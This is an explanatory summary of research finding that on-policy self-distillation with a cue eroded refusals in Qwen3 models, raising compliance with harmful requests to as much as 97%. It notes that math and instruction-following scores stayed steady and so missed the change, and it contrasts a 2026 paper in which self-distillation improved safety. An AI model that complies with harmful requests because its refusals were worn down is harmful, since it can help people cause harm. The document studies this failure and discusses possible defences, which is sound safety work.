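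Qwen3 complied with 31% of 440 other harmful requests before training, up to 97% after training on the teacher's text, and up to 73% after training on its own. When feedback from a simulated user replaced the fixed cue, compliance still rose to as much as 64%, even though the simulated user had instructions to accept refusals. Safety deteriorated more in larger Qwen models. Performance on mathematics and instruction-following held up, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the rise in harmful compliance.

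Training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not have this effect in early trials, though the researchers could find sets of harmless requests that did. They tentatively suggest that the cue slightly changes the first few words of a response and that each round amplifies the change. Much of a model's safety training affects those opening words, so a small change to them can turn a refusal into an answer.

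A frozen teacher would probably have prevented much of this. The cue did not make the original model more compliant, so a student that matched the frozen original with the cue would still have refused. A moving-average teacher would give that protection only for a while. These are inferences, because the teacher in these experiments always matched the latest student. The researchers also leave open whether the same erosion occurs when self-distillation teaches a useful skill such as coding.

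With a suitable prompt, self-distillation can make a model safer. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) used a frozen copy of a reasoning model, with extra safety context in its prompt, to correct the student's own answers. Across five model sizes, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on fixed answers from that copy or distilling from a different model. The changes were mostly in the opening words, where a model either complies or refuses, which is also where Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models had lost their refusals.
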